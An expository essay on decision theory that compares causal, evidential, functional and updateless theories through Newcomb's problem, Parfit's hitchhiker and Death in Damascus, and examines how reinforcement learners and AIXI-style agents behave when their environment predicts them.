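Suppose the driver is 99% accurate about both kinds of traveller. A traveller disposed to pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, which is $10,990. A traveller disposed to keep the money expects to lose $990,000. At the cash machine, however, keeping the money is better by $1,000. The disposition that was best to have in the desert therefore leads to a worse act in the city, as long as the driver predicts slightly better than a coin toss.

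The traveller could close this gap by signing an enforceable agreement, altering itself so that it will pay, or resolving to pay and sticking to the resolution. If it has always reasoned in a way that leads to paying, it doesn't need to do anything beforehand.

### Devices and resolutions

Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. Binding devices like this work, but they usually require giving something up. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) takes an example from the philosopher Edward McClennen in which one player moves first and may trust the other or guard against them. The second player then chooses whether to keep faith with the first player or exploit them. The first player's payoff comes first in each cell.

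| | Second keeps faith | Second exploits |
|---|---|---|
| First trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First guards | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The second player does better by exploiting, whatever the first player does. The first player foresees this and guards against it, so each gets 2, when the first could have had 4 and the second 3. If the second player can give up 0.2 for a device that rules out exploiting, the first no longer needs to guard, and the second ends up with 2.8 instead of 2.

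An agent who buys such devices is a "sophisticated" chooser, who treats their own later choices as facts to plan around. McClennen recommends being a "resolute" chooser instead, who makes the plan and carries it out without a device, saving the 0.2. David Gauthier's constrained maximisation is closely related. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with people it expects to keep theirs, even when breaking them would benefit it more, and maximises in the ordinary way with everybody else.

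A private resolution can fail where a device would succeed, because the other player has to know about the commitment. If the second player privately resolves to keep faith and the first player guards anyway, the second player gets 1, their worst result. Ulysses didn't have this problem because he was protecting himself against a change in his own desires, so a firm enough resolution would have worked as well as the rope. The hitchhiker does need the driver to believe the promise, but a silent resolution is enough because the driver is good at reading people.

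When a resolute agent reaches the cash machine, it has already had the lift because it resolved to pay, and CDT still ranks paying below not paying. If it pays, it is either acting against its own theory or using another theory that counts the plan as a reason. Yudkowsky would prefer that the agent not need resoluteness, and looks for a procedure that gives the same answer whenever the agent applies it.

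### What each theory maximises over

Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are two such procedures. Here they are beside the older theories, where V is utility, x is what the agent has observed and a is an act. The "do" marks the step, described in the previous section, in which the agent directly sets one part of its model.

$$\text{EDT:}\quad \underset{a}{\arg\max}\; E[V \mid x,\ \text{act}=a]$$

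$$\text{CDT:}\quad \underset{a}{\arg\max}\; E[V \mid x,\ do(\text{act}=a)]$$

$$\text{FDT:}\quad \underset{a}{\arg\max}\; E[V \mid do(\text{FDT}(x)=a)]$$

$$\text{UDT:}\quad \pi^{*}=\underset{\pi}{\arg\max}\; E[V \mid do(\text{UDT}=\pi)],\ \text{then take}\ \pi^{*}(x)$$

The first three are simplified from Yudkowsky and Soares. The fourth uses the same notation, with π for a policy, to express a rule that Soares and Fallenstein describe in words.

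| Theory | Chooses among | What changes in the imagined alternative | Use of the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Acts | Everything correlated with the act | Updates beliefs before choosing |
| CDT | Acts | Only the effects of the act | Updates beliefs before choosing |
| FDT | Outputs of the procedure for this observation | Whatever runs or predicts the procedure, and the effects | Picks which output to vary |
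| UDT | Whole policies | Whatever runs or predicts the procedure, and the effects | Looks up the act in the chosen policy |

An FDT agent regards its choice as the output of a mathematical function that may run in several places. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and a good predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither influences the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one showing a different sum while the other stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It doesn't cover every correlation. If both calculators happen to be pink, replacing one with a green calculator would not change the colour of the other. An FDT agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the medical example, because whether someone has the gene does not depend on a prediction of their reasoning.

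In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. One holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. When both boxes are full, CDT and EDT agents compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both. An FDT agent instead compares the expected payoffs of its decision procedure outputting "take one" or "take both" at the sight of a full large box. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and the agent would take both boxes if the large one were empty, "take one" has an expected payoff of $990,010. "Take both" has an expected payoff of $11,000, because the large box would probably be empty. The FDT agent therefore leaves the $1,000 behind, even though it can see that both boxes are full.

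Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this case has the same structure as the hitchhiker. The driver and the predictor each give a benefit worth $1,000,000 only to those who will later give up $1,000. Yet many people think one should pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the vividness of the money and the moral duty to a rescuer explain the difference. If they are right, at least one of the two intuitions is a poor guide.

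Under UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses a policy before taking any observation into account, and treats that choice as fixing every instance of its algorithm, including the one that a predictor reasons about. Soares and Fallenstein show that choosing a policy first isn't enough by itself, because an agent that picks its policy by causal effects alone still ignores predictions that its choice of policy cannot influence. FDT also treats the agent's choice as fixing every instance of its algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a form of FDT that chooses between policies, which makes it very close to UDT.

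### A game about keeping a secret

The difference between choosing an act and choosing a policy appears even in a game without a supernatural predictor. Demski and Garrabrant describe one in which Alice receives a high or low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high.

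These penalties make Bob honest. If he believes that the card is high with probability q, his expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$$

which is smallest when p = q. Alice wants that number to be as low as possible. They play only once, and Bob is good at working out how Alice thinks, but he is in another room and can't see her face.

Alice gets a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, which is her best possible result. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high.

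| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always conceal | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| Reveal when low | 0 | $1 | 50 cents |

Before the deal, Alice would want to commit visibly to concealing her card. After seeing a low card, she can save 25 cents by showing it. A CDT or EDT agent shows it, so concealing a high card gives it away. A UDT agent conceals the card whether it is high or low, because it follows the policy that looked best before the deal.

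Demski and Garrabrant call this game equivalent to a problem known as counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for, say, $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, but an agent asked for the money already knows that the coin has landed tails and that it will get nothing in return. Alice is in the same position when she has a low card. Concealing it costs her 25 cents, and her willingness to conceal it would have saved her 75 cents only if she had been dealt a high card.

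A policy also protects an agent when a predictor shares its forecasts. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if an agent does whatever it is told it will do, the predictor can control it by choosing which self-fulfilling forecast to announce. An agent that always does the opposite can never hear an accurate forecast. An agent therefore influences which forecasts it hears by choosing how it would respond to them.

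### Why a CDT agent would rewrite itself

A CDT agent that can change its own program would commit itself without being offered a device for doing so. Soares and Fallenstein imagine such an agent that is about to be copied exactly and then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy, in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the agent makes itself a cooperator before it is copied, the copy will cooperate too. CDT recommends this rewrite because it causes both players to cooperate.

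Suppose the agent misses that chance to rewrite itself, and each copy gets another after the copying. CDT now advises each copy against becoming a cooperator, because its rewrite can't affect the other copy's program and would only lose it a point. The agent's goals are the same as before, and it still knows that the two programs match. The advice has changed because CDT counts only effects from the moment of decision, and a rewrite after the copying affects one program instead of both.

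In Newcomb's problem, whether a CDT agent commits itself to taking one box depends on when the predictor scans it. Suppose a perfect predictor presents the boxes on Thursday, and the agent can rewrite itself on Tuesday. If the scan is on Wednesday, the agent will rewrite itself to take one box, because this causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in a box it would otherwise have left empty. If the scan was on Monday, the agent can no longer influence what is in the box, and rewriting itself to take one box would only lose it $1,000, so the successor it builds will take both.

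The rewrite matters here only if it can influence the prediction, and it can't influence one based on information from before the rewrite, even if the prediction is made afterwards. Anybody with a copy of the agent's original source code can predict from that copy, however the agent has since changed. Soares and Fallenstein use this to construct an extortion case that no CDT agent would patch itself against, however early it had the chance. They conclude that designers can't simply build a CDT agent and rely on it to fix its own decision theory.

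Yudkowsky calls a decision procedure reflectively inconsistent if an agent using it would wish for a different one, and reflectively stable if not. CDT is not reflectively stable in Newcomb's problem. He allows one trivial exception, an agent so proud of its way of reasoning that no sum of money could make it change. He also concedes that nobody has a general method for calculating the expected utility of one decision algorithm against another, so claims about stability rest on particular problems.

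EDT is unstable too. In Yudkowsky's Newcomb's Soda example, an experimenter gives each volunteer one of two sodas at random. One causes an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and its drinkers are later given $1,000,000. The other causes a desire for vanilla and brings no prize. Anyone who eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. Among earlier volunteers, 90 per cent of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. After drinking, an EDT agent values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so it eats the chocolate. If the agent is asked to commit itself before drinking, it prefers vanilla, because a decision made then is no evidence about which soda it will receive.

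Before the prediction, a CDT agent would bind itself to take one box, but it would refuse to bind itself not to smoke, since this wouldn't remove a lesion. Earlier writers, including Allan Gibbard and William Harper, had treated the two problems as having the same structure. The difference in commitments shows that a predictor and a lesion aren't interchangeable, even by CDT's standards.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT is reflectively stable in fair problems "so far as we know", a claim they base on the cases they have examined and have not proved. An FDT agent at the cash machine doesn't want to become a CDT agent, because in the alternative it imagines, travellers who reason like CDT agents are still in the desert.

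### Does a good disposition make the act rational?

Defenders of taking both boxes can accept nearly all of this. They already say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and they can say that the driver does too. A causal theorist can hold that it would be rational to take a pill in the desert that makes one pay in the city, since taking it would cause the rescue. The theorist can still deny that paying is rational, since paying has no effect on whether one is rescued. Parfit argued more generally that a theory of rationality is not refuted if it implies that an agent should make itself irrational.

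An agent's wish to change its decision procedure is not enough to show that the procedure is bad. Yudkowsky gives an example in which a superintelligence offers a parent two boxes and threatens to kill their child unless the parent chooses by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. The superintelligence can read thoughts, so pretending won't work. An agent that maximises expected utility and can edit its own program should add an exception for this one occasion, but nobody would conclude that alphabetical order is the rational way to choose.

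Yudkowsky gives the same reply as Soares does about unfair games, but with a more exact test. He counts a problem as fair if all agents who make the same decision get the same payoff, however they reached it. The superintelligence cares how the agent decides, whereas the driver cares only whether the traveller will pay.

This answers the complaint that the driver is prejudiced, but the causal theorist can also object that the traveller's decision at the cash machine has no effect on the rescue. Crediting the rescue to that decision therefore already assumes that decisions shouldn't be judged by their effects. Yudkowsky and Soares try to meet this objection with an argument from commitment. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, they say, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one were bound, which avoids the need for a commitment device. A causal theorist will reject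 this inference too, because binding oneself has an effect that the later act lacks. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept the resulting inconsistency over time as rational.

Both sides agree on what a CDT agent would do to its own program, but they disagree about whether a decision theory should recommend its own use. Yudkowsky and Soares think only procedures that do so should be called "rational". This is partly a choice about how to use a word, but it matters to anyone building an agent, because they must choose a procedure and will get the results of everything it disposes the agent to do.

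Fairness is also hard to define. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that punishes anyone who makes the choice a copy of a particular FDT agent would make. The game responds only to behaviour, yet an FDT agent always loses and others may win. They think it should be compared with a matching game aimed at CDT agents, but they have no general way to construct one.

Another reply from some causal theorists is that the agent may not know whether it is the real agent or a copy. If a predictor works by running an exact copy of the agent, then an agent facing the boxes might be that copy, whose choice does cause the contents of the real box. If the odds of being the copy are even, and the copy cares about the real agent's winnings, taking one box rather than both gains $1,000,000 half the time and loses $1,000 the other half. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*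 (2024) proves that, under a suitable theory of self-locating belief and when each copy acts as the agent does, CDT permits every policy that was best beforehand. But CDT can also permit policies that are not the best overall, because the condition is only that no small shift in the policy would improve it.

### Schwarz's critique

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal, which rejected it. His *On Functional Decision Theory* separates his objections to the theory from his complaints about the writing. He finds the theory's advice "insane" in cases such as the transparent boxes. The agent can already see the million, so he thinks what the box would have contained if FDT had recommended something else is irrelevant, because that possibility is no longer open. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement here from neutral premises.

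Schwarz then questions whether FDT agents really do better. The answer depends on where the comparison starts. A traveller disposed to pay is ahead by $979,010 on average if we count from the desert, but one who keeps the money is ahead by $1,000 if we count from the cash machine. Schwarz thinks the more suitable test is how a theory performs across a range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them, and that selfish CDT agents generally win by that test. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains more broadly that writers on both sides say one theory beats another without defining what performing well means. He proposes comparing the results we would see if a whole population were forced to follow one theory or another. This measure at least makes the disagreement clear, though a causal theorist who cares about the single act has no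 reason to adopt it.

Schwarz also describes a case where the wider view seems to hurt FDT agents. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he prefers a miserable life to not existing, and he has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them, and he lives a worse life than a CDT agent in his place. One commenter replied that with perfect correlation the story is impossible, because each ancestor would need a miserable ancestor before him, and that with imperfect correlation FDT still gives the man a better chance of existing. Schwarz answered that he had meant the imperfect version and could see no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in it. The commenter treats a higher chance of being born as a gain,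 which Schwarz refuses to do once the man exists.

An agent may not need a new decision theory to have the good dispositions, since Schwarz would instead give a CDT agent different desires. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cares about its clone's sentence as much as its own never does worse by staying silent, and sometimes does better. A traveller who would mind breaking a promise more than losing $1,000 will pay the driver for ordinary causal reasons. This accounts well for human honesty, but it covers only the situations that the agent's desires fit. Schwarz grants that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but says that such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. That claim is more plausible for people than for software that runs in many identical copies.

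His technical objection concerns the mathematical falsehoods that an FDT agent has to suppose about its own output. In ordinary logic anything follows from such a falsehood, so supposing that FDT recommends taking both boxes would imply both that the large box is empty and that it contains a million. It is also unclear what to hold fixed, including whether FDT would answer other problems differently if it answered one differently. If it would, an FDT agent might choose an act in one situation because of the advantages of a different act in another.

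Yudkowsky and Soares had admitted this gap and called it the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They observe that mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved conjectures, although either the conjecture or its negation is presumably impossible. This comparison helps somewhat while the agent is unsure what its procedure will output, but it helps less once the agent has worked out its output, like the agent in the five-and-ten problem. They also reply that an FDT agent only has to suppose impossible things of a narrow kind, about how predictions of its act would change, and that people do this well enough.

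### Which procedures count as the same?

To use FDT, an agent needs to know which parts of the world depend on its procedure. This is easy to tell for an exact copy. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent might treat exact copies as fully under its "logical control", with much less control over rougher likenesses, but they don't know how that would work. Yudkowsky and Soares simply give their agent a diagram of these dependencies. They think learning the diagram from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

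The difficulty affects even ordinary versions of Newcomb's problem. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a predictor that sorts people into categories and looks up what earlier participants in each category did, without modelling the agent's reasoning. FDT might still recommend taking one box if imagining a different output also meant imagining that those earlier participants had acted differently, but the paper calls this a "rather extravagant hypothetical". According to the paper, FDT applies most clearly when the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts. The two predictors could have equally good records, and an EDT agent, who considers only the record, would treat them alike. An FDT agent would have to find out how each one works.

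Two agents may also run the same decision rule with unequal computing power. Suppose the stronger agent can simulate the weaker one in a prisoner's dilemma and learn its move before choosing. Once it knows that move, the stronger agent may stop treating the two choices as linked, and so defect. If the weaker agent expects this, it defects too, and both do worse than two identical, less capable agents would. A rule against using the simulation would help here, but in rock-paper-scissors a player would want to use it.

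### Possibilities that nobody foresaw

UDT also requires the agent's earlier self to have been able to consider every situation in which its policy might apply, because the agent follows the policy that this earlier self would have chosen. An ideal Bayesian agent meets this requirement, since its beliefs at the start already cover every possible world and every observation it might make. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an embedded agent has to be able to think of new possibilities. Its earlier self therefore doesn't know enough to make all of its decisions.

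Alice can settle on concealment before the deal because she knows that there are two kinds of card. If she picks up a kind she had never imagined, she has no policy for it. She could decide afresh from what she now sees, as CDT and EDT agents do, and Bob may have predicted that she would. Or she could ask what she would have committed to if she had thought of such a card in time. She would then have to imagine an earlier self who knew something that the real one did not, and decide how much of her present knowledge to give that self. If she gives it too much, it will know which card she holds and will tell her to do whatever is best now.

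## What do maximising learners do when their environment predicts them?

In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends taking both boxes however strongly the agent expects to take only one. With other predictors, CDT's advice can change as soon as the agent starts to follow it. The standard example is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and he dies if he and Death are in the same city. Death has already chosen a city by predicting, very reliably, where the man will be.

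Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), score survival as 10 and death as 0. If the man thinks that Death is in Damascus with probability q, then under CDT the expected value of staying in Damascus is 10(1 − q) and that of fleeing to Aleppo is 10q. If he is 80 per cent sure that he will stay, and trusts Death to have predicted his choice, q is 0.8. Staying is then worth 2 and fleeing 8, so he resolves to flee. But once he has resolved to flee, he should expect Death in Aleppo, and staying looks better.

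### Choices that survive being made

Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who developed EDT, proposed a test for such cases in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent assumes it has made that choice. The test separates the decision from the act that carries it out. The man supposes he has decided on Aleppo, then compares what would happen if he went with what would happen if he stayed after all.

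Taking one box fails this test in Newcomb's problem. An agent that assumes it has decided on one box should expect to find the million there, and carrying out the other act would bring it $1,001,000. Taking both boxes passes. In Damascus, neither city passes, but a coin toss does if Death can predict only the odds and not how the coin lands. A man who stays with probability p has an expected score of

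$$p \cdot 10(1-p) + (1-p) \cdot 10p = 20p(1-p)$$

which is highest at p = ½, where he survives half the time and scores 5 on average. At those odds the two cities are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the toss.

Brian Skyrms turned the test into a process. His deliberator raises the probability of any act that looks better than its current average prospects, recalculates, and repeats. When the man is 80 per cent sure of staying, staying is worth 2 to him and fleeing is worth 8, so his average prospects are 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2. Fleeing is worth more than this average, so he becomes less sure of staying, and he ends up giving each act a probability of one half. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both accept that a causal theorist should deliberate to such a resting point. Arntzenius takes the mixed decision itself to be the rational outcome, while Joyce takes the resting point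 as the set of beliefs from which CDT should judge the acts. The acts tie there, so on Joyce's view the man may do either.

This stops the agent from changing its mind endlessly, but a predictor can still exploit it. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed this in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) with an example called the adversarial offer. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time, and the buyer cannot randomise.

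Let P₁ and P₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted a purchase of the first and the second box. They can't add up to more than 1, so at least one of them is ½ or less. A CDT buyer therefore values the better box at

$$\max\{3(1-P_1),\ 3(1-P_2)\} \ge 1.50$$

and pays $1 for it. But whichever box it buys, the seller foresaw that purchase with probability 0.75. The box contains $3 only a quarter of the time and is worth 75 cents on average, so the buyer loses 25 cents.

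The buyer knows all of this. An EDT agent refuses, because buying a box is evidence that the box is empty. A CDT buyer could also keep its dollar by refusing, but refusing isn't ratifiable, since a buyer that has decided to refuse should expect to find $3 in both boxes. It still buys under Skyrms's process, because at an even split between the boxes, each looks worth at least $1.50. The day before, the same agent would pay 20 cents to be kept away from the sale, although it could avoid the loss for free by declining to buy.

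A causal theorist can answer that the contents are fixed and that, given the buyer's beliefs at the moment of purchase, one box really is a bargain. This is the usual defence of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but it is harder to accept here, because nobody rewards irrational buyers and every buyer can walk away without losing anything. The defence would be stronger if the buyer had an unpredictable coin. Tossing it to choose a box would give the buyer a 50 per cent chance of $3 for its dollar, so the seller would lose money on average.

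### What a learner settles on

None of these agents has to learn anything, because they are told how good the predictor is. A machine may have to find out by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour. A value-based learner uses its experience to estimate the reward that follows each action, written Q, and increasingly favours the action with the highest Q (the argmax).

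Bell and colleagues study what happens to such learners when the reward depends on the agent's policy as well as its action. Their motivating example is a self-driving car. In a trial where the car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, careful driving looks good because other drivers don't know which style they are meeting. Once a careful model is common, other drivers learn that it always gives way and start cutting in, as researchers have reported on real roads. The trial missed this problem because it tested careful driving only as part of a random policy, while the manufacturer deployed a policy of always driving carefully.

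Their version of Newcomb's problem illustrates the same point. The opaque box holds 10 with probability p, where p is the learner's probability of taking only the opaque box, and the transparent box always holds 5.

| Probability of taking one box | Average reward after one box | Average reward after both boxes | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
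| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. A learner that takes one box nine times in ten averages 9 when it takes one and 14 when it takes both, so it starts taking both more often. As the predictor responds, both averages fall, but the gap between them stays at 5, so the learner keeps taking both more often until it always does and earns 5. Its estimates are accurate throughout, but it uses them to compare actions under its current policy rather than to compare policies.

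Bell and colleagues prove a general form of this. They assume that the learner becomes greedy in the limit, meaning that it eventually takes only actions with the highest Q, and that its Q-values become accurate if its policy settles down. Then any policy it settles on is ratifiable in every situation it meets infinitely often. If another action had a higher expected reward under that policy, the learner's Q-values would eventually reflect this, and it would move away from the policy. The standard methods for updating Q meet the second assumption if rewards change smoothly with the policy and the learner stores a separate value for each action, never stops exploring and uses suitable learning rates.

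When rewards do change smoothly, a ratifiable policy always exists, but it need not be the best one. When two copies of a policy play a symmetric game, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing its move alone. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only such policy is to defect. In a game where two copies get 2 points each if both choose A, 1 point each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise, a learner may settle on A, on B, or on choosing A a third of the time, which earns only two thirds of a point on average.

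The result for Newcomb's problem depends on whether the predictor can foresee the agent's act or only its policy. In the usual version, it predicts the act with fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary reinforcement learning model covers this version. Taking one box is followed by higher rewards, so a value-based learner should learn to take one box. They think predicting the policy is more realistic for software, since anyone with the source code may know the odds of each action without knowing the next random draw.

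A learner that stops exploring need only satisfy a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action satisfies this, so a learner could keep taking one box because it had stopped checking what two boxes would pay. Even the weaker condition can exclude the best policy. In one example, the environment heavily penalises any departure from an even mixture of two actions, and the first action always pays 1 more than the second. The best policy takes the first action 50.5 per cent of the time, but no greedy learner stays with it, because it keeps seeing that the first action pays more.

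### Learners that never settle

Some learners can't reach a ratifiable policy. An epsilon-greedy learner takes the action that looks best and explores at random with a small, shrinking probability. In Death in Damascus the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, and this learner never mixes evenly, so it never settles. It goes to one city until its results there are bad enough that the other looks better, then switches.

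Switching between cities doesn't protect the learner. Even if it spent half its days in each city over the long run, Death would know which city it preferred on any given day, and the learner would almost always go there. With an exploration rate of 1 per cent, the formula above gives an average score of 20 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.2, compared with 5 for tossing a coin each day.

A softmax learner is more flexible. It takes action a with probability

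$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{Q(a)/\beta}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(b)/\beta}}$$

where β is a "temperature" that falls over time. At a high temperature it chooses almost at random, and at a low one it nearly always takes the action with the highest Q. It can still mix actions late in learning if their Q-values are close enough together. Bell and colleagues tested it on a lopsided version of the story in which being caught in Aleppo scores 5 instead of 0. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. In at least 20,000 runs for each cooling schedule they tried, each 5,000 rounds long, the learner reliably found this mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough.

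Slow cooling isn't always sufficient. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which an even mixture is the only ratifiable policy, but a softmax learner close to that mixture learns to move further from it. They prove that the learner almost surely never converges. They suspect the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent plays each move as often as the learner does. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Five simulated runs support this, but they haven't proved it.

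Always playing rock would be a good policy in that game, since the opponent would play rock too and every round would be a draw. But the learner can't settle on this policy. While it plays almost nothing but rock, paper wins nearly every time, so it shifts towards paper. Its opponent shifts with it, and then scissors looks best. The learner suffers losses of 10 along the way. Settling on the even mixture, which is ratifiable, would be worse than drawing every round, since it scores −3 on average.

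These examples are tiny and were chosen to cause problems for the learners. Most of a self-driving car's surroundings respond only to what the car does, and Bell and colleagues expect value-based methods to remain useful in such partly Newcomb-like settings. One remedy they mention is to learn a value for each policy instead of each action. That avoids the error in the table above, but there are far more policies than actions, and it is not yet clear how practical the method is.

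### Planning when actions are evidence

A learner with a model of its world can plan ahead instead of relying on averages. It then has to decide whether its own actions count as evidence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, worked out what CDT and EDT recommend when an agent acts and observes many times. Their agent belongs to an environment with a hidden state s, which may influence both what the agent does and what it sees. In Newcomb's problem, s is whether the opaque box is full. For a single action a and observation e, the two theories predict

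$$\text{EDT:}\quad P(e \mid a)=\sum_s P(s \mid a)\,P(e \mid s,a)$$

$$\text{CDT:}\quad P(e \mid do(a))=\sum_s P(s)\,P(e \mid s,a)$$

The only difference is whether the agent revises its belief about the hidden state when it considers the action.

When an agent takes a sequence of actions, EDT has two versions. An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence. A policy-evidential agent treats its whole plan as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. CDT has only one version, because a CDT agent doesn't treat its own actions as evidence and so learns nothing from its plans.

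The two kinds of EDT agent choose differently in a variant of the medical example, in which a parasite makes people ill and also fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and harmless, but infected people do it more often. The agent may first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. Both EDT agents would leave the kitten alone. The policy-evidential agent considers this at the start, concludes that it is probably healthy, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent draws that conclusion only when it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor first. The CDT agent sees the doctor and pets the kitten.

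In another of their examples, an agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that will fine it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A CDT agent signs if the prediction hasn't been made yet, and leaves with about $700,000. EDT agents don't need the contract, because they take one box anyway.

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Both boxes |
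| Newcomb with a contract | Don't sign, one box | Don't sign, one box | Sign, one box |
| Kitten | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet |
| Kitten with a doctor | See doctor, don't pet | Skip doctor, don't pet | See doctor, pet |

Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility an agent following it gets, and they find that no theory does best on every problem. They also assume that the agent has an accurate model from the start, lives for a fixed number of steps, and gives every action some positive probability.

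CDT's choices also depend on how much of the uncertainty the modeller assigns to the hidden state. Two models can differ in this while giving every sequence of actions and observations the same probability, and the difference can affect CDT's choices but not EDT's. If the model has only one possible hidden state, CDT chooses the same actions as action-evidential EDT. A modeller who described the box's contents as a chance event after the choice would therefore get a CDT agent that takes one box. This description gets the causal order wrong, but no one could detect the mistake from the agent's observations alone. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to decide what belongs in the hidden state.

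### Hypotheses that contain the agent

A universal agent such as AIXI starts without an accurate model and must learn one. The usual guarantee requires what game theorists call a grain of truth, meaning that the agent initially gives the true hypothesis some positive probability. Meulemans and colleagues explain why this is hard to arrange for two Bayesian agents learning about each other. Suppose each has a list of policies that the other might follow. The first agent works out its best policy, which may not be on the second agent's list. Adding it changes the second agent's beliefs and therefore its best policy, which may now be missing from the first agent's list. Adding that policy restarts the cycle. The lists therefore have to be rich enough from the start to include the policies of the agents that use them.

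Reflective oracles make such lists possible. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer by itself. A reflective oracle takes a program and a number q, and reports whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than q, even when that program consults the same oracle. This seems to allow a paradox. A program could use the oracle to check whether it will itself output 1 with probability above one half, and output 1 only if the answer is no. Both a plain "yes" and a plain "no" would then be false.

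The oracle avoids contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly q, which is one half here. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly one half and the random answer is allowed. The problem has the same structure as Death in Damascus, with the oracle as Death and the program as the man who always does the opposite, and the solution is the same even mixture.

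Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist and used them to define a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include worlds containing agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can approximate the agent more closely the longer it runs. However, the agent itself still has unlimited computing power, so the theory's implications for a machine that can improve itself are unclear.

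Joint AIXI has no grain of truth because, like AIXI, it is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so Wyeth and Hutter treated its actions as if an adversary had picked them. It is also short-sighted in the action-evidential way, since it treats its next action as evidence but not the actions it intends to take later.

Reflective AIXI has a grain of truth but treats its own policy as separate from its environment. Meulemans and colleagues therefore give their agents hypotheses about whole universes, each of which specifies the agent's policy π and its environment ν together. An agent's beliefs about the two can then be linked. For a prior w, they measure the strength of the link in a universe as

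$$S=\log\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

which is zero when the policy carries no information about the environment.

In a simple one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. An agent might assign probability 0.45 to both players cooperating, 0.45 to both defecting, and 0.05 to each mismatch. Each player then has a 0.5 probability of cooperating, so S for mutual cooperation is log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.85 bits.

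When this agent considers cooperating, it becomes 90 per cent sure that the other player will cooperate, and expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If it considers defecting, it expects 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so it cooperates. An agent that treated the two moves as independent would give the other player an even chance of cooperating whatever it did itself. It would expect 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it would defect. With these payoffs, an agent with linked beliefs does better by its own estimate to cooperate when the probability of matching moves is above 0.75.

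This is EDT's reasoning. Meulemans and colleagues chose it because it lets similar agents cooperate and because it suits present AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities but don't easily represent causal interventions. They left out FDT, partly because they found it hard to formalise for agents that act many times.

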